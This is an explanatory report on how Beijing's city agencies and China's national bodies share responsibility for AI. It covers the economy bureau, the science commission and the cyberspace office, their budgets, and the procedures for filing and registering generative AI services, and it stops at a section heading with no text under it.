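# How Beijing divides responsibility for AI between its economy bureau and other agencies

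## The city agencies and the national bodies above them

Beijing is one of four Chinese cities with the rank of a province, and its government pursues its own policy on artificial intelligence (AI) within national plans and rules. The city government has no AI department. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the economy bureau) builds up the industry. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the Administrative Committee of Zhongguancun Science Park, which work as one office (the science commission), fund and organise research. The office of the municipal Party committee's cyberspace commission (the cyberspace office) regulates online content, and since 2023 it has handled companies' filings for public generative AI services such as chatbots. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform (the development commission), the city's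 economic planning department, has a coordinating role.

The two national bodies above Beijing's agencies are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for industry, software and telecommunications, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public generative AI services. How much either can require of a city agency depends on the type of agency.

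### Government departments and a Party organ

The economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) describes itself in its 2026 budget paper as a constituent department of the municipal government (市政府组成部门), the usual type of department in a Chinese local government. It covers industry, software and information services, and "informatisation" (信息化), the official term for the spread of digital technology through the economy and the state.

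The official English account, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology*, lists eighteen duties. None mentions AI by name, but several are broad enough to include it. The bureau writes development plans and industrial policy for software, high-tech manufacturing and emerging industries, approves or records certain investment projects, supports small companies and plans the city's digital infrastructure. It also organises major state and municipal science projects within its own sectors, which is close to the science commission's work, and sets policy on the security of industrial control systems, which is close to the cyberspace office's. The remaining duties, including those for radio frequencies, arms production and the city's nuclear emergency headquarters, have little to do with AI.

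The science commission is also a government department, with a complication that the next part explains. The cyberspace office belongs instead to the Beijing committee of the Chinese Communist Party, whose name comes first in the office's full name, 中共北京市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室. The office's 2026 budget paper lists six duties. They include managing online content, punishing websites that break internet law, coordinating cybersecurity and informatisation for the whole city, and directing the building of Party organisations inside internet companies. The last covers other tasks assigned by the Party committee, the municipal government and the Party's cyberspace commission in the city. This list doesn't mention AI either, nor does the list of the same duties in the office's final accounts for 2025, *2025年度部门决算公开*.

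The cyberspace office is a Party organ, so it needs a basis in state law to fine companies. It therefore does its regulatory work as the Beijing Internet Information Office (北京市互联网信息办公室), a government title for the same staff. The budget paper uses only the Party name, so a reader who knows the office from its regulatory notices may not recognise it there. In Nanyang, a smaller city in central China, the office with the equivalent government title, 南阳市互联网信息办公室 (2024), published a list of its legal powers. The list contains one kind of inspection and one kind of penalty, both based on the national Cybersecurity Law.

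### One office, two legal bodies

The science commission and the Zhongguancun committee work under an arrangement called 合署办公, which the cyberspace office's budget paper defines as one working apparatus with two organisational names. The cyberspace office has a similar arrangement with a Party committee for internet companies set up in 2021. English-language material makes it easy to mistake the commission and the Zhongguancun committee for separate, neighbouring agencies. Beijing Municipal Government's official account of their duties, *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee*, renders the Chinese term as "operate at the same location".

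The commission and the committee operate as one organisation but are legally separate. The commission, 北京市科学技术委员会, is a constituent department of the municipal government, like the economy bureau. The committee, 中关村科技园区管理委员会, is a dispatched agency (派出机构), which a government sets up to look after a particular area or matter. It manages Zhongguancun Science Park, Beijing's national high-tech zone, which has sixteen local parks. The commission is also called the Beijing Foreign Experts Bureau, but no separate legal body exists under that name.

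The arrangement dates from about 2021. The committee's accounts for 2020 still list the Zhongguancun body alone, with its own duties and no mention of a shared office. By the third quarter of 2021, the economy bureau was listing the two names as a single entry in a progress report on the city government's priority tasks. The committee's budget for 2022 includes the shared-office wording.

The commission and the committee share one staff, so when both names appear on an AI policy, they do not indicate an agreement between two separate agencies. For example, Science and Technology Daily reported in *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) that both were among the joint issuers of a three-year plan for using AI in scientific research.

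The two bodies also share one list of 21 duties. Many of these concern research, including plans for basic research, the city's natural science fund, large technical projects, and "new-type R&D institutions", a category of research institute that the office sets up and manages. Other duties are more commercial. The office arranges trial uses of new technology, promotes the transfer of results to companies and, on the Zhongguancun side, cultivates "strategic emerging industries" and "future industries". Those last two phrases could equally describe the economy bureau's work, and the list ends with a clause that divides responsibility for research and industry between the office and the bureau.

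### Guidance and command

Chinese administrative law distinguishes between leading a department and guiding it. The Organic Law of the Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments places every department of a provincial-level government under the unified leadership of that government. Where a law or administrative regulation provides for it, the matching ministry in the State Council, China's cabinet, also gives the department professional guidance (业务指导) or, in some fields, leads it.

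Professional guidance gives a ministry less power over a local department than leadership, which lets the ministry give the department orders. A ministry that only guides can issue plans and standards, explain how it wants the department to apply a rule, and ask for reports. The local government still decides the department's staff and budget and gives it orders.

MIIT guides the economy bureau. Their remits are worded almost identically, and MIIT sets the direction of this field for the whole country. *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), MIIT's three-year plan for the AI industry, called for breakthroughs in key products and for the use of AI in manufacturing. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other national departments issued opinions on "AI + manufacturing", Zhitongcaijing reported in *Eight departments*. They aim for a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027 and the use of three to five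 general models in manufacturing.

A few months later the economy bureau issued its own plan for AI in the industrial internet, the networks that connect factory equipment and software. It set targets for 2028 of 100 high-quality industrial data sets, 50 solution providers and 100 industrial agents, meaning AI systems that carry out factory tasks. The bureau also pledged to "actively seek" the support of national ministries, according to *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* (路轶晨, 2026). Such wording is typical of a department that shares a ministry's aims and hopes for its funding. The two documents are similar, but that does not show that MIIT ordered the Beijing plan.

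Despite its name, the Beijing Communications Administration (北京市通信管理局) belongs to MIIT rather than the city. Through it, the ministry directly licenses and supervises telecommunications and commercial internet services in Beijing. An AI company that needs a telecommunications licence for its website therefore deals with this administration, not the economy bureau. The Beijing Municipal Government describes the bureau's role in public communications networks as "participating in the overall planning".

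The science commission's counterpart is the Ministry of Science and Technology, judging mainly by their matching duties, since the commission's 2026 budget paper names no guiding ministry. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) also described an AI research plan for the city as "under the guidance of" that ministry and the municipal government. The national reorganisation of 2023 moved the guidance of high-tech zones and national innovation demonstration zones, including Zhongguancun, from the science ministry to MIIT, and work on foreign experts to the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security. The shared office in Beijing still does all three kinds of work, so it probably takes guidance from more than one ministry, and for Zhongguancun from MIIT, as the economy bureau does.

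Like the city's cyberspace office, the national CAC has both Party and state roles. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) dates the CAC to 2011 and says it carries out the work of the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law, as the Nanyang office quoted it in December 2024, makes the CAC, as the national cyberspace department, responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work and related supervision.

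The cyberspace office remains an office of the city's Party committee, funded through the city's budget, rather than a branch of the CAC in the way that the Beijing Communications Administration is a branch of MIIT. But its first duty is to carry out national law and policy on cybersecurity and informatisation, and for generative AI it works within a national procedure under the CAC. On generative AI, the CAC can shape the office's daily work more closely than MIIT can shape the economy bureau's, although neither national body employs the staff who do that work.

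### Which division handles AI

The 2026 budget for the economy bureau proper (北京市经济和信息化局本级) lists 31 internal divisions, none with AI in its name. They include planning and finance, divisions for cars, food and medicine, the trade union and the office for retired staff. The divisions for digital industry, electronics, intelligent manufacturing and equipment, and information infrastructure could each be responsible for part of AI.

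Within the bureau, AI most likely falls mainly to the division for informatisation and software services (信息化与软件服务业处), which is also titled the division for integrating industry with information technology. The bureau's recent AI plans fit both titles. One is the 2026 industrial internet plan. The other, summarised in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy* (2025), offers up to 30 million yuan to eligible software companies that build services around AI applications. This is an inference from subject matter, because the bureau's budget papers do not assign AI to any division. Other divisions may well handle chips or robots.

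The cyberspace office is no more explicit about AI. It names fourteen of its sixteen divisions, including those for online information services, for law enforcement, and for network data and technology, and none has AI in its title.

### The 2026 budgets

The budget papers show how differently the agencies work. The table gives planned spending for 2026. The Zhongguancun committee has its own line because it publishes a separate budget.

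| Budget | Legal form | Planned spending, 2026 | Change from first 2025 budget | Share for projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy bureau | Government department | 5.90 billion yuan | +15.6% | 96.0% |
| Science commission | Government department | 10.34 billion yuan | +8.9% | 96.8% |
| Zhongguancun committee | Dispatched agency, same office as the science commission | 1.86 billion yuan | −0.1% | 95.8% |
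| Cyberspace office | Party organ | 0.26 billion yuan | +0.8% | 47.1% |

The economy bureau and the science commission mainly distribute money. Staff and running costs take up less than 5% of what each plans to spend, compared with more than half of the cyberspace office's budget. The cyberspace office supervises companies but does not finance them, and the science and technology line in its summary table of income and spending (*收支总表*) is blank. Its small budget is therefore a poor measure of its influence on AI policy.

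It is unclear whether the Zhongguancun committee's figure is additional to the science commission's 10.34 billion yuan or part of it. Both papers list the same nineteen subordinate budget units, including the commission and the committee themselves. These lists describe the shared organisation, not which units' money each total includes, since the committee's list includes the commission, whose budget is more than five times the committee's total. The two figures should probably be added, because the committee reports its own income, carry-over and staff costs and has separate final accounts, *2025年度部门决算（公开）*, which show spending of 1.85 billion yuan for 2025. Adding them would bring the shared office's total to about 12.2 billion yuan. Given the uncertainty, the total is best stated as a range of 10.3 to 12.2 billion yuan.

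These totals cover everything the agencies do, not just AI. The science commission's units include offices for laboratory animals and for the technology market, and one of the economy bureau's divisions handles the city's obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Zhongguancun committee has set aside 450 million yuan to help high-tech companies of all kinds grow. The explanatory text of the four budgets gives no figure for AI, and the agencies' totals can't be used to compare their AI spending.

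The totals are also only initial budgets. The economy bureau first budgeted 5.11 billion yuan for 2025, but its final accounts show that it spent 7.23 billion, 42 per cent more. Most of the increase came from money the city added during the year for advanced industries and small companies. The bureau also spent 155 million yuan from the general budget under the science and technology heading, for which it had originally budgeted nothing.

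## 2018 to 2023: research goes to the science commission, industry to the economy bureau

The economy bureau took its present name in the last months of 2018. Its progress report for the third quarter of that year, *市经济信息化委2018年度三季度绩效任务落实情况*, still uses the old name, the Economy and Informatisation Commission. By 27 December the bureau had used the new name on its article for a national conference on industry and information technology, and its self-assessment for 2018 uses it too. Local governments across China were reorganising at the time. People's Daily announced on 5 November that the central authorities had approved the reorganisation plans of 29 provinces, most of which copied the national reform of March 2018, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre on China.

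The new name made little visible difference for AI. The old commission was already trying to draw private money into the industry through a city fund for advanced industries, and it planned new sub-funds for AI and intelligent manufacturing. By the third quarter of 2018 it had confirmed 17 partner sub-funds across all industries, with commitments of 18.1 billion yuan. Its officials also joined a meeting with five Beijing AI organisations, including the search company Baidu and the computer-vision company Megvii.

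The science commission handled AI research. The city issued its AI research plan in November 2018 and set up an AI research institute on the same day, Xinhua reported. The commission also looked for partners abroad, and its accounts for 2020 include the cost of a trip to France and Britain, with a stop at the Alan Turing Institute, to bring AI courses and teachers to Beijing.

### Two national AI zones

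Beijing has two national AI zones with similar names, one for research and one for industry. The science ministry supports the National New-Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zone (the research zone), and MIIT supports the National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone (the application zone). Both are policy programmes for the city rather than physical sites.

The research zone came first. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) supported it in a letter to the city government dated 20 February 2019, and the science commission announced it that day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing launches pilot zone for AI development* (2019), the commission wanted to make Beijing a major source of AI theory, ideas and talent. But it also promised platforms for applying AI, which would help officials work out policy and regulation. Six months later, the ministry's *Guidelines for National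 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) explained how other cities could apply and set a target of about 20 zones by 2023.

The economy bureau launched the application zone on 9 June 2021 and published an implementation plan for it. That year it also issued a plan for where to build AI computing capacity in 2021–2023, according to its 2021 work summary. Each city agency therefore had its own national programme to cite when it worked on AI.

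### A shared office and a written boundary

The science commission and the Zhongguancun committee probably began to share an office in the first half of 2021. According to a science commission paper from February 2022, the general offices of the city's Party committee and government issued the two bodies' joint staffing regulation as document no. 5 of 2021. The economy bureau's task report for the second quarter of 2021 already lists them as one entry.

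The joint office's list of duties ends with a paragraph on the division of work with the economy bureau, item 21 in the science commission's 2026 budget paper. The list has no such paragraph for any other agency. It first asks the two sides to coordinate on innovation and to bring companies, universities and research institutes closer together, and then divides the work:

- The science commission organises and supports companies' technical innovation and research. It leads on turning research results into products (科技成果转化), and it writes and carries out the policies for this.
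- The economy bureau adjusts the layout and structure of industry and deals with problems in how industries run. It concentrates on industrial planning, the allocation of market resources, and the promotion and use of products, and it helps companies grow.

The paragraph divides the work by stage, from research to market, and does not mention AI or any other technology. An AI company can therefore expect to deal with both agencies as it develops.

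The clause most likely dates from the 2021 staffing regulation. The commission's 2020 accounts, which list seventeen duties under a 2019 regulation, do not include the clause, but the February 2022 paper has it word for word. The Zhongguancun committee's 2025 accounts, published in 2026, repeat it with no substantive change.

In the 2020 version, the science commission had to act "together with relevant departments" (会同有关部门) in six places, including its planning of high-tech development and industrialisation, but all six mentions have since been removed. Perhaps the drafters thought that a clause naming the economy bureau made the general wording unnecessary. The commission now plans high-tech industrialisation with no stated partner, and only the closing clause suggests a limit. The commission also gained a duty for "application scenarios" (应用场景), which are real settings, such as a hospital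 or a government service, where companies can try out new technology.

### Where the duties overlap

The clause is clearer than the duties around it. The Beijing Municipal Government's list of economy bureau duties has no matching paragraph, and it includes work that the clause seems to leave to the science commission. The table follows an AI company through four stages.

| Stage | Agency under the clause | Duties of the other agency that also apply |
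|---|---|---|
| Developing a technique | Science commission | The economy bureau guides innovation and organises major technology projects in industry and software |
| Turning it into a product | Science commission | The economy bureau promotes the industrial use of research results |
| Finding the first users | Economy bureau | The science commission organises application trials and is responsible for application scenarios |
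| Growing into an industry | Economy bureau | The science commission plans high-tech industrialisation and fosters "future industries" in Zhongguancun |

For example, a Zhongguancun company whose software finds faults in parts on a production line could ask the science commission to fund the research and the economy bureau to include the work in a major industrial software project. When the company first tried the software in a factory, the commission could treat the factory as an application scenario, and the bureau could treat the trial as a demonstration of a new product. Neither list requires the company to choose one agency or prevents both from supporting the same work.

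The science commission was paying for work close to production before the clause existed. In 2020 it put 84.9 million yuan into 22 projects in Huairou, a district in northern Beijing with a large science park. Thirteen developed results from universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other nine helped local companies become "bigger and stronger" (做大做强), the phrase the clause later used for the economy bureau's work. One of the 22 produced a robot that loads grain into a liquor distillery's stills. The clause did not end such spending. The commission's 2026 budget includes a new project to improve contract drug development and manufacturing.

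Most of the spending nevertheless follows the clause. According to its accounts, the economy bureau spent 5.99 billion yuan on industry and information in 2025, counting all its funds, and 199 million, less than 3% of its total spending, on science and technology. At the Zhongguancun committee, science and technology made up 97.6% of general-budget spending. These budget headings are a rough guide, because the committee's science and technology spending appears to include developing its business parks.

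### The same AI goals on one task sheet

Every year the city government turns the mayor's work report into a list of tasks, and the city gazette of 26 April 2021 carries the list for that year. For each task the government names one or more responsible units (责任单位), the agencies answerable for it. The economy bureau's second-quarter report covers the tasks in which it had a part. Four of them mention AI research or the technical services around it, and the science commission and the economy bureau are responsible units for all four:

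- Task 4 was to support new-type R&D institutions in fields including AI, quantum science and brain science.
- Task 5 combined basic research with work on core technologies, among them AI.
- Task 18 was to support public platforms for research, testing and start-ups in AI and other fields.
- Task 54 included an open platform combining computing power, algorithms and data for AI.

The science commission is listed first on all four. Chinese task lists usually put the leading agency first, so the order fits the clause. Other entries on the sheet fit it too. The economy bureau is listed first for self-driving vehicles, where the science commission does not appear, and is the only responsible unit for the city's digital economy programme.

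The bureau seems to have taken from each shared goal the part that suited its own work. For task 5, on basic research and core technologies, the first achievement it reported was the launch of the application zone. For task 54, it described a blockchain computing platform, support for satellite networks and an industrial data centre, but did not mention the AI platform. Under the other two tasks, it wrote about optical chips, services for small companies and a cell-therapy site. Its report naturally leaves out whatever the science commission was doing under the same headings.

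The agencies' work also overlapped in application scenarios, where the city wanted at least ten showcase settings for new technology, more than a hundred typical applications and more than a thousand fast-growing companies. The science commission was again named first. The economy bureau mainly contributed data. It reported that 23 city departments had made more than 1,100 items of government data available and that companies had shared another 112.

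The same sheet lists the cyberspace office under data security, data trading, digital trade and network upgrades, but not under any of the four AI tasks. In 2021 the city still treated AI as a matter for its research and industry agencies.

### The economy bureau's role in the digital economy

The economy bureau gained a second route into AI through data, this time using local law. In April 2021 it applied to the city's justice bureau for a regulation on the digital economy, and in December the municipal people's congress accepted the case for one. The resulting *Regulations for Promoting Digital Economy in Beijing* (Standing Committee of Beijing Municipal People's Congress, 2022) took effect on 1 January 2023.

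Article 5 makes the economy bureau responsible for organising, coordinating and guiding the promotion of the digital economy. The bureau writes the plans and advances major projects. About twenty other kinds of department, including those for science and technology and for cyberspace, contribute within their own remits. Article 13 includes AI in the city's new technology infrastructure, article 23 lists it among the core industries of the digital economy, and article 27 covers its use in medicine and research.

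The regulation leaves AI research with the science commission. Article 23 directs the city and district governments "and their corresponding departments" to support basic research and work on core technologies, without specifying which department does what. But the bureau gained a firm hold over public data, which AI developers need. It works with other departments on the standards for cataloguing this data, and each year it works with the districts and public institutions to draw up the list or plan of data to open to the public. The 2021 boundary clause does not cover data or computing power, unless "market resources" includes them.

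Six weeks after the regulation took effect, the bureau moved further towards research. In a white paper issued at an AI industry conference on 13 February 2023, it promised to help leading companies build a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", which OpenAI had released less than three months before. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that the bureau would also support an open-source framework and help companies, universities and research institutes work together on key AI technologies.

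Under the clause, helping a leading company grow is plainly the bureau's work, while organising joint research on key technologies is much closer to the science commission's. Large language models are hard to assign to either agency, because training one is a research project and the trained model is the product. The clause depends on a gap between research and product, and there may be almost no gap for a company that develops these models.

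### The science commission drafts the 2023 plan

The white paper also mentioned making Beijing a source of AI innovation "with global influence". In April 2023 the science commission used almost the same words in the title of a draft plan for public comment, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*. The draft's first sentence presents the plan as a way to build both national AI zones, the economy bureau's and the commission's own.

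Only some of the draft's sixteen tasks are research in the ordinary sense, such as work on theory, algorithms, trustworthy AI, chips and deep-learning frameworks. Others fall well within the economy bureau's field, including new computing centres in Haidian and Chaoyang districts, help for promising companies, and the next phase of the self-driving zone. The task on public data is explicitly meant to implement the digital economy regulation. The commission also chose an industrial target as its example in the drafting note (起草说明), a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025 and growing by at least 10% a year.

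The science commission was drafting a plan for the whole city, which had to cover every agency, so the draft should not be read as the commission claiming all this work for itself. The arrangements for running the plan do favour the commission, however. The draft placed coordination under the office for building Beijing into a science and technology innovation centre, for which the commission serves as secretariat. It also called for a stronger municipal AI task force (专班), a temporary group drawn from several departments, under the vice-mayor responsible for science. The task force was to work out the detailed division of duties among its members, so two years after the boundary clause the drafters evidently thought that AI still needed its own division of duties.

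The city government issued the final version on 30 May 2023, the same month as a separate set of 21 measures on general-purpose AI. The official English summary, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), keeps the sixteen tasks and the task force, but names no unit responsible for any task and no leader for the task force.

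Task 15 of the sixteen was work for the internet regulators, not the science commission or the economy bureau. It called for "inclusive and prudential" supervision of AI. In the commission's draft, this meant keeping in regular contact with companies whose online services could sway public opinion or mobilise people, guiding their safety assessments, and having more algorithms filed with the authorities.

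## From 2023: the cyberspace office handles generative AI filings

National rules for this supervision followed within weeks of the city's plan. In July 2023 the CAC and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which took effect on 15 August. The six were MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. Although MIIT helped issue the rules, the new work in Beijing went to the cyberspace office, not the economy bureau.

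### Which services must file or register

The Interim Measures cover services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 write in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that, in principle, the measures also exclude a company that runs a question-answering tool only for its own staff.

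The filing duty applies to public-facing services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning those that can influence what people think or bring them together to act. A chatbot open to everyone is the clearest example.

The clause containing this phrase, quoted in a guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry bureau, requires a safety assessment and the filing of the service's algorithm. It mentions neither a separate filing for models nor a registration for applications. Regulators seem to have developed both in practice, and the CAC now describes them in its regular notices. According to the latest, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), generative AI services file with the CAC, while applications that directly call a filed model, for example through an API, register with the local cyberspace office instead.

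朱 and 吕 write that a company can usually add prompts, workflows or a searchable document library to a filed model without a new filing. Substantial fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, may require one, but no public rule sets a threshold. 朱 and 吕 suggest considering whether the company has changed the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) or its abilities, and whether the company now controls the model independently.

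Many Beijing companies have had to file models after fine-tuning them. Of the 201 models on the city's list in early January 2026, 92 were independently developed and 109 were fine-tuned from models already filed, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). That English page calls filing "registration", so its wording does not match the names of the two Chinese procedures.

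### Why filing goes through the CAC

The Interim Measures reuse the filing procedure from the national rules on recommendation algorithms. The CAC also led the drafting of those rules and issued them jointly with MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator. Companies were already filing algorithms through the CAC before the Interim Measures existed.

The filing criterion also fits the CAC's remit, since it concerns a service's possible effect on public opinion. MIIT's approval of the rules lets it act within its own field, but its local counterparts have no role in the filing procedure. Even the guide on the Guangzhou industry bureau's website directs companies first to the provincial cyberspace office and then to the CAC.

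Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) is more critical, describing China's censorship as increasingly extending to the design and operation of AI systems. The official safety requirements partly support this. The first group of risks they list is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. But they also cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Political control helps explain why the content regulator is in charge, but it explains only some of what companies must test.

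### How a company files its own model

A Beijing company with its own model goes through five steps:

1. It applies to the cyberspace office, which has one telephone line for both questions and applications, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).
2. It submits an application form and supporting papers. These usually include a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
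3. The cyberspace office reviews the papers and may try out the service. It can ask for corrections before passing the application up.
4. The CAC reviews the application and, if satisfied, completes the filing and gives the service a number.
5. The CAC publishes the service's details. The company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page, and must label AI-generated content.

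The safety tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers training data, the model and the safeguards around the service. Its predecessor, a February 2024 technical document called TC260-003, called for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Companies also needed two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

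The Chinese word for filing, 备案, normally suggests that a company only notifies the authorities. Here it works more like approval, because the company needs a number that the CAC issues only after a review. The city's own publicity refers to phone assistants whose filings the central cyberspace authorities had "approved" (批准), according to 千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026).

Algorithm filing remains a separate task under the older rules, which require a provider to complete it online within ten working days of starting the service. The provider submits a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the information to be published. A company with its own chatbot may therefore have to complete two filings, both through the CAC's offices.

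### How a company registers an application

Registration is shorter because the underlying model has already been through the CAC's review. The company first checks that the model has a filing number and that its application only calls the model, without substantially retraining it. The company then tells the cyberspace office who runs the application, which model it calls, what it offers and how the company will keep it safe. The office handles registrations without sending each one to the CAC for review. The company must display the model's name and the filing or registration number, as it would after a filing.

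A supplier's filing does not exempt a company from registration. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model to its own product through an API and assumed that no further procedure applied. After an inspection, the local cyberspace authorities told the company to correct this. Using an API does not guarantee the lighter procedure either, since the model may not have been filed.

### Two Beijing companies and the economy bureau

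Suppose a company in Haidian has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. It tests the model against the national standard and applies to the cyberspace office. It corrects its application if asked, then waits for the CAC's decision. It also completes the algorithm filing. It doesn't need approval from the economy bureau.

A second company builds a travel assistant on another firm's filed model. It writes instructions for the model and connects it to a hotel database, but doesn't change the weights. The company registers with the cyberspace office and displays the required details. If it later retrains the model on millions of customer conversations and runs the new version itself, it should ask the office whether it now has to file.

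Neither company has to go through the economy bureau to launch, but either might want its funding or help finding industrial customers. This support does not replace a filing or registration.

### How many services have filed

The CAC normally publishes new figures every two months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025. The figures for the first four months of 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a second Digital Policy Alert entry of the same name, and 朱 and 吕. The business news outlet 第一财经 reported the summer figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row is from the CAC's notice of 20 November.

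| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings at end | Total registrations at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026 the authorities recorded 497 filings and 520 registrations, more of each than in all of 2025. Registrations rose especially fast after June. Companies were probably building more products on existing models, but a national campaign against unregistered services had also begun in April. The totals do not separate registrations for new products from late registrations of older ones.

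Beijing announced at a press conference on 28 February 2026 that 216 of its models had completed filing. The average wait had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which also lists the cyberspace office, under its government title, among the participants. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks Second Globally in 2025 Digital Economy Benchmark City Evaluation* (2026) confirms the date and identifies the city government's information office as the host. The economy bureau also took part, but its deputy director's remarks in Deep News' *Beijing Advances Global Digital Economy Hub Status* (2026) are about the digital economy and robots, not filing.

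The two-month average is the city's own figure, and GMT8 Press does not explain how officials measured it. If they started counting only when a company's papers were complete, companies that had to prepare several drafts would have waited longer. The wait also depends partly on the CAC's review, which the city does not control.

Beijing had 259 filed models and 195 registered applications by 23 July, when the city held another press conference. Filed models reached 319 by 24 September, the most of any Chinese city or province, according to 孙 and 张 in *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (2026). There were 325 filed models by 28 October. Registered applications reached 352 by 19 November, including 106 in the latest batch, according to 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

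The city's claim in January that it had 30% of the country's filed models looks slightly high. Its 201 models were about 27% of the CAC's total for the end of 2025, and by late October its share was about 26%.

### Help and money for companies that file

Beijing promised to help companies with these procedures before the Interim Measures existed. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, measure 19 of its 21 measures on general-purpose AI, from May 2023, offered regular contact and guidance on safety assessments and algorithm filing. Measure 18 proposed trials of more flexible supervision in parts of Zhongguancun.

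The cyberspace office later began giving one-to-one guidance to companies preparing to file. The city credited this guidance with the shorter wait and said it had helped 54 models complete filing and 43 products complete registration. The office has also set up four "large-model service stations" (大模型生态服务站), in Haidian, Chaoyang, Mentougou and Yizhuang. The stations provide free help by explaining the rules, offering safety testing and checking application papers before the office reviews them.

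In July 2026 Li Degang, a deputy director of the office, said it would try letting the stations handle registrations themselves. The office would spot-check products the stations had reviewed and judge the stations each year on product quality and the number of registrations, 千龙网 reported. The quality checks will be important because counting registrations could encourage stations to approve products too readily.

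The office also offers help beyond compliance. It has held nearly 30 events, with about 14,000 attendances from more than 1,800 companies, to explain policy and help companies find computing power and places to use their products. Helping companies find computing power and first users is close to the work of the economy bureau and the science commission, and an AI company may approach all three agencies for the same kind of support.

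Filing can also qualify a company for subsidies. In October 2025, draft measures for Beijing's sub-centre, the administrative district in the city's east, proposed up to 1 million yuan for a company that newly completed a generative AI filing and put its product to good use. Filing an algorithm for synthetic content could earn up to 200,000 yuan, within an overall limit of 1 million yuan per company a year. Under another article, companies making general-purpose AI agents could receive up to 5 million yuan for computing and model costs if the agents had a launch number and were in an app store for the first time. The draft thus proposed to pay companies partly for completing a procedure the law already required, and to make the cyberspace authorities' decisions a condition for industrial subsidies.

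### Enforcement

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, called 清朗·整治AI应用乱象. Its first phase targeted missing filings and registrations, weak content filters, deliberate corruption of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to the July 2026 AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. They also removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal or prohibited information.

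The Beijing office combined companies' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and investigating leads. According to the office, as reported by 千龙网, the first phase in the city corrected 35 problems and removed 92,800 pieces of prohibited information, and the office acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps. These figures cover several kinds of misconduct and do not show how many services had failed to file or register.

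Further national rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC issued them in April with four other national bodies, again including MIIT. Providers must not deliberately blur the line between person and machine, design a service to replace real social contact, or exploit a user's illness or age to encourage unreasonable spending. They also must not give users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

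Beijing's cyberspace office is now responsible for implementing these rules. The filing system has also begun to record such services. The 133 new filings in the CAC's notice for September and October include one human-like service and three services that run on mobile phones.

The office's published campaign results do not name a penalised AI company or mention a fine. The Interim Measures set no fines but refer regulators to penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

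Companies may also lose access to users without any formal penalty. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings to its app store during the campaign, according to Merits & Tree, so an app without the right number may never reach the store's customers.

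## 2024 to 2026: AI tasks are assigned agency by agency

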